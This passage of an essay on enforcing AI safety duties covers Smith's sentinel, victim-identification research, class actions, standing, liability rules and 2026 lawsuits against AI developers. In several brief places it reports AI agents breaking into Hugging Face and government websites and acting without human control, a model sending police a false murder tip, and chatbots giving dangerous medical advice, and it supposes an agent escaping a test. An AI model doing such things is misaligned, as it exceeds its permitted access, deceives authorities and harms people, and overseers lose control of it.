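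But the danger is much easier to picture in the sentinel's case, because everyone understands what happens if the enemy arrives while he is asleep. If a developer fails to report that its model behaved strangely during an internal trial, a bystander needs some technical knowledge to see what might follow. Developers who deliberately ignore an obvious danger may therefore provoke a good deal of anger even when there is no victim, while those who neglect more obscure duties provoke hardly any anger.

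### Does the sentinel fit Smith's theory?

Scholars disagree about whether Smith contradicted himself. Elsewhere in the book he writes that only proper resentment of an injustice, attempted or committed, can justify hurting our neighbour. Stalley reviews three responses:

- Alan Norrie concludes that the two positions contradict each other.
- D. D. Raphael treats the sentinel as an exception that proves the rule. The punishment may be right because it is so useful, but it is still unjust to the sentinel, and Smith was mistaken to call it just.
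- Knud Haakonssen finds two senses of justice in Smith, a narrow one that concerns injuries to individuals and a broad one that includes whatever a community needs to survive. Military law belongs to the broad sense and takes priority.

Stalley objects that these solutions might work for armies but don't explain ordinary regulation. Most trade rules are not vital to a country's survival, so on a strict reading of Smith, punishing anyone for breaking them would be unjust. Stalley's own solution, which he calls highly speculative, is that a law creates new rights and expectations. Once most people obey the law, anyone who disobeys takes unfair advantage of them, and they may resent that person. An impartial spectator can share their resentment even if the forbidden act was harmless before the law.

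If Stalley is right, developers that comply with an AI safety duty are victims when another developer breaches it. A firm that delayed its launch by a month to finish its tests has a clear grievance against a rival that skipped them, and it understands the subject much better than a typical member of the public. But the firm has to know that the rival skipped the tests. Its resentment also depends on most firms obeying the duty. If four out of five developers ignore it, the fifth may feel more foolish than wronged, and few outsiders will see the other four as cheats.

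Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño (2025), in *El caso del centinela*, argue that the sentinel is not an exception. They compare punishment to eating. We usually eat because we are hungry, but the deeper purpose is to stay alive, and someone who has lost their appetite through illness can still eat by thinking about that purpose. Similarly, resentment usually moves us to punish, but the deeper purpose is to preserve society. When resentment is weak, we can still punish for that purpose.

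Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño also think that the sentinel deserves his punishment. Watching is his only job, and his whole country has trusted him to do it. He would probably have stayed awake if his own son's life had depended on it, so by falling asleep he showed too little regard for everyone else. This defence is ingenious, but it is hard to reconcile with Smith's remark that the crime seems slight in itself. They reply that without an actual invasion we don't feel the immediate anger that an injury provokes, so we have to reflect before we see how serious the negligence was.

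Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño and their opponents can both accept that people don't naturally feel much anger at the sentinel, and that is the important point for enforcement. Their dispute still affects which AI duties could be enforced without that anger. Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño would let the public interest take the lead only when society's survival is at risk. They cite Smith's *Wealth of Nations* on banning grain exports during a famine and banning small banknotes to prevent a collapse of the banks. On that view, people could come to support harsh penalties for breaching a duty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but not for breaching a duty to report thousands of minor billing errors.

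### When the penalty seems too harsh

Smith told his students about a British law that made exporting wool a capital crime, because the government believed the country's prosperity depended on keeping wool at home. In Stalley's account, ordinary people saw nothing wrong with selling wool abroad, and nobody would help execute a man for it, so the government had to reduce the penalty to confiscating the cargo and the ship.

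This is a problem for any plan to compensate for poor detection with larger penalties. In the earlier example of a diffuse breach, somebody notices the breach and traces it to the developer 15% of the time, and a successful action follows in 40% of those cases. Suppose the 40% figure holds for a fine of $10 million, which gives an expected penalty of $600,000. If the legislature raises the fine to $100 million, officials and juries may be reluctant to impose so much for a breach with no obvious victim. If they act in only 10% of traced cases, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. Raising the fine tenfold has then raised the expected penalty only two and a half times, leaving it below the $5 million cost of compliance. If they acted in only 3% of traced cases, the larger fine would deter less than the smaller one.

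These percentages are invented, and $100 million may not shock anyone if the developer is rich enough. But the wool law suggests that the chance of imposing a sanction depends partly on its size. People who set penalties for hidden breaches probably have to explain the danger to the public as well as calculate the fine.

### Anger at a machine

Smith remarked that we are briefly angry even at a stone that hurts us, until we remember that it can't feel anything. He thought that for resentment to be fully satisfied, its object must have caused the pain, be able to feel pain in return, and have acted from a design we disapprove of. Dogs and oxen meet the first two conditions, which is why people in his day put them to death for killing someone.

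An AI system can cause harm. Whether any current system can feel or intend anything is disputed, but most people angry at a chatbot would get little satisfaction from hearing that its developer had deleted it. They would have to direct their anger at the people who built or used it, whose motives may seem ordinary. Suppose a loan officer rejects applicants from a particular district because he despises the people who live there. A bystander who learns this will be angry at once. If a model rejects the same applicants because of a pattern in old repayment data, the families lose just as much, but nobody despised them. Smith's theory predicts that people will resent the lender less in the second case, though it allows for resentment if somebody knew about the pattern and did nothing, or never bothered to look.

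Shared responsibility may reduce the anger further. Smith noticed that when several people have helped us, we tend to feel we owe each of them less, but he did not extend this point to resentment. If resentment divides in the same way, the model's supplier, the chatbot's developer and the hospital in the earlier chatbot case would each face only part of the patient's anger. But the patient might instead be fully angry with all three.

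People can condemn acts that hurt nobody. According to Rottman and Young (2019), people sometimes condemn violations of purity, which include acts they find degrading or disgusting, even when someone has only imagined them. They explain that people treat impure acts as evidence of bad character but more readily attribute harmful acts to circumstances. Some uses of AI might provoke that kind of disgust, but a missing test report almost certainly won't, and the developer can point to circumstances such as competitive pressure.

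### Does one named victim count for more than many?

A popular version of the argument, which goes further than Smith's, is that people care more about one identified victim than about many unidentified ones, so diffuse harms will always get less attention. Psychologists call this tendency the identified victim effect. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported that settling who the victim was made people care more, even if they learned nothing else about that person. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, argued that an identifiable victim evokes more sympathy and so attracts too large a share of resources.

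The effect now looks very small, and may not exist. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and the help that people offered. With a correlation that small, and if donations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about an identified victim would give more than one who read about an unidentified victim about 53% of the time. If identification made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

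The average combines different results for single victims and groups. When researchers identified a single victim, the correlation was .10, which raises the 53% to about 56%. When they identified a group, it was −.09, so identification may have reduced giving, although only eight of the 41 effects came from groups.

Even a correlation of .05 may be too high. Journals have often preferred to publish studies that find an effect, so small studies that find none are more likely to be missing from a meta-analysis. The researchers who calculated the .05 saw little sign of this problem. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman later reanalysed the same body of research, found moderate evidence of it, and produced a corrected estimate of .002. The largest studies had similar results, including one with 12,802 participants in which the correlation was .004.

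Maier and his colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 14.93 in favour of no effect, which means the data were about fifteen times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. A reader who began undecided should now be about 94% confident that there is no effect, and one who began 80% confident in the effect should now give it a chance of about 21%. These percentages are approximate because a Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the analysts assumed.

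Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) also repeated the 2007 experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists theirs as a failed replication in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in what people gave (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%).

Another team repeated an experiment that Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had published in 2005. The original participants were just over a hundred Israeli students, who offered the most for a single identified child. In the replication, the researchers analyzed responses from 1,835 of the 2,003 Americans who completed the survey. Each participant read about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a drug. Some also saw names, ages and photographs. All participants then said how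 much of an imaginary $5 payment they would donate. Neither the number of children, nor the identifying details, nor the combination of the two made a detectable difference to the amount offered.

The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because about 36% of people in one of the groups offered the whole amount. But the same result supports a different claim, that people are insensitive to scale. Participants offered about $3 on average whether there was one child or eight, so they did not care less about the larger group, but their concern did not grow in proportion to its size. Divided equally, the money comes to $3 for a single child and less than 40 cents for each of the eight.

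Participants did offer less to children with Russian names and nationality than to children described as American. The difference was modest. A participant who read about American children would be more generous than one who read about Russian children about 57% of the time. Sympathy may therefore be weaker when AI harms foreigners, as often happens when a developer sells its model around the world.

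### Punishment and the number of victims

None of these experiments involved punishing anyone. Giving money to a sick child requires a victim but no wrongdoer, and Smith thought affection and resentment work differently. Someone might give the same amount to help one victim or eight, but still want a heavier punishment for a person who had injured eight.

Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell tested this more directly in 2010. Their summary, reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Scope insensitivity in juries*, describes three studies. In the laboratory, people judged a crime less severe and recommended less punishment when it had more victims. In ten years of real verdicts, juries imposed higher punitive damages, the sums added to compensation in order to punish, when fewer people had been harmed. The researchers called this the scope-severity paradox. Cognition and Culture's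 *The scope-severity paradox* points out that almost anyone, if asked directly, would reject a rule that punishes people less for harming more victims.

If the paradox were reliable, duties that concern diffuse harm would be much harder to enforce, because the developer would face less anger with every extra victim. It should be treated with caution, though, because cases with many victims also differ from cases with few in other ways. *Multiple killers face lower penalties*, published by the TUC, the British trade union federation, and based on a Guardian article, suggests that lines of responsibility may be easier to deny, though it adds that the laboratory results make a lack of empathy hard to rule out as well. A jury that has already awarded $200 million in compensation may also see less need to add a punishment.

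The laboratory studies avoid those problems, but Nordgren and McDonnell explained their results by the identified victim effect, and later research on donations has cast doubt on that effect. Their finding could still be correct for some other reason, or the effect could be stronger for punishment than for giving. Settling this would take large, independent replications of the punishment studies, and for now it seems unwise to assume that more victims mean less punishment.

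The order in which people judge harms may also affect how strongly they condemn them. In a conference poster, *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser (2022) proposes that people readily condemn a worse act more strongly than one they have just judged, but hesitate to condemn a lesser act less strongly because they don't want to appear to play down the harm. Suppose someone rates the seriousness of a breach that harmed ten people at 5 out of 10. She might then rate a breach that harmed a thousand at 9. If she had rated the larger breach first, at 9, she might give the smaller one 8, because a lower score would seem to dismiss the suffering of ten people.

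If Geiser is right, people respond more to the scale of a harm when they consider smaller harms first. Most people come across AI incidents in the news one at a time, with no smaller harm to compare them to. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by using a written schedule of penalties that accounts for the number of victims, rather than relying on how a case feels.

### What sympathy needs

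Donation research offers little support for the claim that one named victim outweighs many unnamed ones, and the evidence from punishment is too uncertain to make up for this. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, though the clearest result comes from hypothetical donations of up to $5.

To want a developer punished out of sympathy, people usually need to perceive both a victim and someone who has wronged that victim. Almost by definition, people can't feel for a victim they don't know about. The evidence that they also need to perceive a wrongdoer comes mainly from Smith's observations, which are persuasive but not experimental. His stone-thrower example shows that obvious recklessness can provoke some anger even without a victim. So sympathy weakens when a victim or a wrongdoer is missing, but it does not vanish.

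Sympathy can strengthen enforcement, but only after somebody has noticed the breach and traced it. People can't sympathize with victims they don't know about, or blame a developer for harm that can't be traced to it. A diffuse harm can have millions of known victims, but each has lost too little to arouse much feeling. If public anger doubled the chance of a successful action in the earlier example of a diffuse breach, from 40% to 80%, the overall chance of a sanction would rise from 6% to 12%. Even with a fine of $10 million, the expected penalty would rise only from $600,000 to $1.2 million, against a compliance cost of $5 million. Anger could cost the developer more than this if it drove customers away, but they too would first have to hear about the breach.

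### One case standing for many

Campaigners can respond by finding one person whom the hidden harm has affected and telling that person's story to represent everyone affected. A reader who would skip a report on postcodes and credit scores might follow the story of a family who lost a house because a model rejected their mortgage application, and might then want the lender to answer for all its refusals. In Science 2.0's account of the scope-severity research, Nordgren says that details about one or two victims partly solve the similar problem with mass crimes, and gives Anne Frank's diary as an example.

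The failed replications do not defeat this reply, because the family's story only has to give people a victim to imagine where they had none before. It doesn't have to move them more than a thousand unnamed families would. Smith's theory also allows feelings to change in this way. Stalley argues that people who learn to imagine the victims' situation can become indignant about practices they used to tolerate, such as domestic abuse.

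But some harms don't make good stories. Nobody will feel moved by a typical victim of the $3 overcharge. A campaigner could look for an unusual victim, such as a pensioner whose account went overdrawn because of the missing $3, but the public might then blame the bank's overdraft fee.

Vivid cases can also lead regulators to investigate the wrong developer. Suppose a regulator has enough staff for only one investigation. One developer's chatbot recommended a poisonous mushroom to a man who died, and his photograph has been widely published. Another developer's program helps doctors decide which patients need a scan. A fault in the program causes one extra missed diagnosis for every 10,000 patients, and it has assessed 5 million, so about 500 people have a serious illness that their doctors should have found. Nobody can identify those 500, because doctors miss some diagnoses anyway. If the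 regulator follows public feeling, it will investigate the chatbot. That might still be right if the chatbot is likely to cause more deaths, but the publicity about one death isn't evidence that it will.

The developer may also respond too narrowly to a vivid case. It could block questions about mushrooms within a day but leave the chatbot just as unreliable about berries and household chemicals. The public would think the problem had been fixed, and pressure for a wider inquiry would probably fade.

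Public anger after a visible accident can also fall on the wrong firm. As Smith's remarks on carelessness suggest, a developer that took nearly every reasonable precaution might suffer more for one highly visible accident than a reckless developer suffers for a thousand hidden ones. Lawsuits by bereaved families, which have a named victim from the start, could add to this imbalance. Developers would then learn to avoid recognisable victims rather than harm in general. A company might withdraw its chatbot from medical advice, where mistakes harm identifiable patients, and keep selling a credit model whose harms show up only in statistics.

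It would help if campaigners and officials drew cases at random from everyone the fault had affected, because the stories they told would be more likely to be typical. But that requires a list of those people, and nobody has one when the harm is unseen.

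## Can the people harmed, or officials acting for them, enforce the duties?

A person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer without waiting for public outrage. She has a stronger reason to act than any official and may know things about the harm that no official does. What she can win depends on what she has lost and what she can prove.

Suppose one of the 10 million customers in the earlier billing example reads her bill closely, which is unusual, and wants her $3 back. California's small claims courts handle minor disputes without lawyers, but filing a claim there costs at least $30. She may recover the fee if she wins, but not the five hours she spends on the case. A lawyer working for a contingency fee of a third of whatever she wins would earn only $1, so she drops the claim.

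### One lawsuit for ten million people

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The overcharge becomes a single claim for $30 million, and a third of that would pay for a very good lawyer. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that without class actions no one would sue over such small individual losses, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

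People do bring class actions over thinly spread AI harms. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes one in which two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading people about privacy, because workers at outside companies read their conversations. Few people would pay a lawyer to sue over a stranger reading one chat, and most would never find out that it had happened.

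A class action can proceed only if a judge agrees that the members' claims have enough in common. That is easy to show when every member paid the same $3 charge. It is harder for job applicants whom a screening model rejected, since each had different qualifications and some would have been turned down anyway.

Developers can also use contracts to prevent class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, and the US Supreme Court upheld that requirement. A similar clause in a chatbot's terms of service could turn one claim for $30 million back into 10 million claims for $3 each. The clause would probably not bind the rejected job applicants, who never agreed to the developer's terms.

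Even a successful class action may pay victims little. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) that the median claim rate was 9% in settlements that required people to file a claim. Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, not who receives it, so low claim rates matter most when the unclaimed money goes back to the developer.

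### When a risk does not count as an injury

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. To have it in an American federal court, claimants must show that they have suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. Losing $3 is a concrete injury. If the billing agent also labelled the customer a likely fraudster in the company's files, the label may not count as a concrete injury while nobody has looked at it.

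The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert linking his name to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had matched only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people who were in the same position during a seven-month period. According to the Court's summary, reproduced by the law firm Severson, TransUnion had sent reports with these alerts to third parties for only 1,853 of them.

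The lower court had let all 8,185 sue, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) recounts. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, allowed only the 1,853 to seek damages for TransUnion's careless procedures and turned away the other 6,332, about 77% of the class. According to Troutman's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021), the principle is that a risk of harm is not a concrete injury if the harm never materialises. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the 6,332 to a woman who gets home safely after driving just ahead of a reckless driver. He also remarked that many of them would first learn of their injury when they received a cheque compensating them for it.

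That remark describes unseen harm well. Kavanaugh took the class members' ignorance as a sign that they had not suffered, but it was also why they could not protect themselves.

The case also shows the limits of statutory damages, which are sums that a law fixes in advance so that claimants need not prove what they lost. The credit reporting law offers $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and the jury had awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages. At that rate, removing the 6,332 from the class reduces the total from about $8.1 million to $1.8 million. Statutory damages can make tiny losses worth suing over, but after *TransUnion* Congress cannot use them to get a claim about risk alone into federal court. They can also far exceed the harm, as when a law granting $100 to every overcharged customer would cost the developer $1 billion for $30 million of harm.

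Under the ruling, people facing a serious and imminent risk can still ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The residents whose waterworks run on an untested model might therefore get an order to test it, though not compensation for having been in danger. Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that state courts, which set their own rules on standing, might hear the claims that federal courts refuse.

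### Harm that is real in total but unprovable in each case

A civil claimant usually has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. Suppose 10,000 people follow an exercise plan from an AI health app, and the plan raises their risk of a lasting injury from 10% to 15%. About 1,500 get hurt. Around 1,000 of them would have been hurt anyway, so the plan caused the other 500 injuries, or a third. Nobody can tell which injuries those are, so each claimant can show only a one-in-three chance that the plan caused their injury. All 1,500 therefore lose, even if the developer accepts these figures.

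If each injury costs $100,000, the developer's liability changes with the size of the risk as follows.

| Risk with the app (10% without it) | Injuries | Injuries the app caused | Chance it caused a given injury | Harm it caused | Damages under the more-likely-than-not test | Damages under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | 200 | 17% | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
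| 15% | 1,500 | 500 | 33% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| 21% | 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | $110 million | $210 million | $110 million |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% | $200 million | $300 million | $200 million |

No claimant can win unless the app more than doubles the risk, and if it does, every claimant wins, including those it did not hurt. Many AI harms probably fall below that threshold, because a system that adds to a common risk rarely doubles it. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins warn that excess cases can understate how many people an exposure harmed, since some who would have been hurt anyway may have been hurt sooner or in a different way. The true chance that the app harmed a given claimant could therefore be above a third, but the claimants would struggle to prove it.

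Under proportional liability, each claimant receives damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused their harm. The app's developer would pay each of the 1,500 a third of their loss, $50 million in all, which equals the harm the app did. Shavell's paper on uncertain causes favours this approach for that reason. But the court must know how many people would have been hurt without the app. If it believed the risk without the app was 13%, the damages would fall from $50 million to $20 million. Proportional liability also doesn't help people who never suspected the app.

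Sometimes claimants know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), many companies had sold pregnant women a drug that caused cancer in their daughters years later. The daughters could not identify which company's drug their mothers had taken, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from the companies according to each one's share of the market.

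This market-share liability worked because the companies had sold the same drug. Chatbots differ from one another, and the approach would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. If five firms each had a fifth of the market, a firm that prevented $1 million of harm would reduce the damages it owed by only $200,000. The firm would still do more safety work than if it paid nothing.

### A catastrophe too large to pay for

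A claimant can win and still collect little if the developer cannot pay. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, warning that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurers are also excluding smaller risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies by mid-2026.

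Even large developers need insurance to be able to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) gives estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic's value, but that value depends on what investors expect the company to earn. Those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe that its own model had caused, so the money would not be there for the victims.

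### Liability alongside regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) concludes that society often does best to use both liability and regulation, and uses a formal model to show how they fit together. Suppose half of all developers could do $10 million of harm and half could do $50 million, and a regulator cannot tell which are which. A single standard suited to $30 million would be too strict for the first group and too lax for the second. If victims sued successfully half the time, the riskier developers would already take the care appropriate to $25 million. The regulator could then set a lower standard, suited to the safer developers, and rely on lawsuits to make the riskier ones take more care.

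Hidden harms undermine this division of labour. If victims succeed only 6% of the time, the riskier developers take the care appropriate to $3 million, which is less than even the lower standard requires. Lawsuits then don't make developers more careful, and the regulator has to set the standard as if nobody could sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues for giving liability a larger role. Tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Weil thinks regulators do not know enough about AI to prescribe the right precautions, whereas a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will look for them itself. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI, so that developers pay even if they were careful. Claimants would then not have to identify which precaution was missing.

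Because developers could not pay for the largest catastrophes, Weil also proposes that courts charge them for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $2 million of damage, and the court finds that the same failure had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add the expected cost of that disaster, $100 million, as punitive damages. The developer would then owe $102 million while it could still pay.

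This plan seems a good idea for risks that give warning through smaller accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face, a visible attack on a known victim that could have been much worse. But courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislatures would have to change the law, and the one-in-10,000 figure would be very hard to establish. The plan also depends on somebody noticing the smaller accident and suing over it. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online might never produce such an accident.

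Other lawyers think existing law already gives developers reason to fear being sued. In a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warn that a developer could face substantial liability if it falls short of the industry's leading safety practices. The threat of liability helps most with practices that a court can compare across firms, such as whether a developer ran a test that all its rivals ran.

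### The families suing over chatbots

The lawsuits over deaths involving chatbots are examples of private enforcement where the victim is known and the loss is enormous. For parents who have lost a child, the harm is serious enough to justify the filing fee. They may also have the chat logs, which record word for word what the product did.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a roughly 25-day plan for stopping her medication, praised her for refusing a blood test, and told her that a pain in her head was not dangerous the day before she is thought to have died. Proving that this advice caused her death may still be difficult, because the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medication as prescribed. Neither that finding nor the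 low level of medication in her body establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible (IBTimes UK, *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, 2026).

OpenAI has also disputed what caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

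In other cases the dispute is over whether OpenAI had a legal duty to protect the victims. Survivors of a school shooting in Canada brought 30 more suits in September 2026 (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI replied in November that it should not have psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. A week later it asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

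These families have benefited from the number of similar suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners added four suits in October to a dozen earlier ones. California's courts are handling many of them together, so the lawyers can share much of the work. In late 2026 the major questions of causation and duty were still open, and OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan family's claims in court.

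Nobody could bring a similar suit over harm to the information environment. Suppose popular chatbots keep mixing invented statistics into their answers, users repost the statistics, and after five years the people of a town no longer believe anything they read about local politics. A resident who sued would have to show an injury of her own. Federal courts regard a complaint that everybody shares equally as a "generalised grievance" and leave it to elected politicians. A man whom a chatbot had falsely called a thief could sue for defamation, so courts would hear a few cases about harm to individuals but none about the town's loss of trust.

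To try to get around this difficulty, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026, asking a California court to stop them from developing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a state law against unfair business practices and lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The nonprofits also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health.

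The nonprofits' own injury, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, is that they had to divert resources from other planned work. The choice of court matters because the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), whereas the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot gain standing in federal court just by spending money to oppose something. If the nonprofits succeed on this point, advocacy groups could sue in place of victims who do not know they have been harmed. It is still uncertain whether a judge would halt a whole industry's research at their request.

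### Officials who need no injury of their own

State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can sue on behalf of the public without finding a victim willing to sue over a $3 overcharge. They can also seek penalties that do not depend on anyone's loss. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 10 million overcharges as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion, though judges can and do award far less. Only officials can enforce some duties, such as SB 53's transparency rules, because private citizens have no right to sue over breaches of them.

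On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws and creating a public nuisance. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* lists their demands, which include financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida, which had sued in June, asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled.

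Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. This avoids the problem of causation, because a false statement is itself a breach and officials do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular injury. But a developer could protect itself by promising less instead of testing more. Rules that require developers to publish their safety practices would partly prevent this, since a firm could not simply stay silent.

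Attorneys general may choose cases much as private lawyers would, favouring a case about a teenager's death over one about a biased credit model. Most of them face elections, and the October complaints focus on children, suicide and violence, although they also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. Money may matter too. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. According to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*, at least six states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies. Such firms often work for a share of what the state recovers, which lets a small office take on a very large company but also favours cases likely to end in a large settlement.

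The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. By that standard, both the overcharged customers and the 6,332 people who the Supreme Court held lacked standing would seem to have suffered substantial injury.

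The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed it. In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas (legal demands for information) to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that the FTC reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives. Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* says that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when the investigation became public.

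Subpoena power matters a great deal when harm is unseen. A private claimant must usually know enough to file a plausible suit before she can demand a company's documents. The FTC can demand documents before deciding whether it has a case, so it can find breaches that no victim has noticed.

The Federal Trade Commission's sanctions are weaker than its powers of investigation. For unfair or deceptive conduct, it can generally obtain civil penalties only from a firm that has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first offence may cost little. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer use its main method of winning consumer refunds directly in court. Consumer law is also poorly suited to some AI incidents because the people harmed may not be the developer's customers. When an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false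 tip about a murder, for example, it endangered people who were not Anthropic's customers.

### Weak political pressure, and when it becomes strong

Legislatures could fix many of these problems by creating new rights to sue, raising penalties or hiring more investigators. They are more likely to do so if voters press them, but free-riding keeps most large groups from organising. Mancur Olson called such groups "latent" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and thought that most large lobbies exist as by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. For example, nurses worried about an unsafe diagnostic program already have a union that can take up the matter, while people refused credit by a model have no organisation and do not know one another.

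In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who benefits. When a few pay so that many benefit a little, he expected the few to fight hard and the many to take little notice. A rule that makes a handful of developers spend $25 million each on testing, to spare millions of people a small harm, fits this category, and the developers have the money to monitor every line of the bill.

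In September 2026, technology leaders accepted something much milder. They signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and when someone asked President Trump whether the agreement was binding, he replied that it was "morally" binding, as The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports. Some developers have called for stricter rules on themselves. Wilson's scheme does not predict this, although a firm can gain from a rule that burdens its rivals more.

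Wilson knew that laws of this kind sometimes pass, and he called the process entrepreneurial politics. A skilled politician or campaigner uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. American car safety law is a standard example. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry's designs in a 1965 book, General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

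Several people tried to take on that role in 2026. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI came from both parties, and Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation. The nonprofits sued nine days after midterm elections in which Democrats, who were stressing the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. All of them could point to a scandal, because AI agents had reportedly broken into companies and government websites.

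Entrepreneurial politics tends to be better at passing laws than at enforcing them. Wilson noted that reformers may lose interest once they win, while the regulated firms deal with the new agency every week. Scandals also draw attention to visible harms, as the poisonous mushroom did in the earlier example. If an AI agent hacks a government website, a campaigner can show the public a log, a date and an angry official, but she has nothing to show them for the exercise app's 500 injuries.

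## Which AI harms do existing records capture, and which do they miss?

A campaigner looking for evidence would probably start with a public database of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on volunteers, most of whom submit news articles about AI failures. Human editors then decide whether each article describes an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor, in which language models sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards that could have led to harm, and irrelevant stories. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

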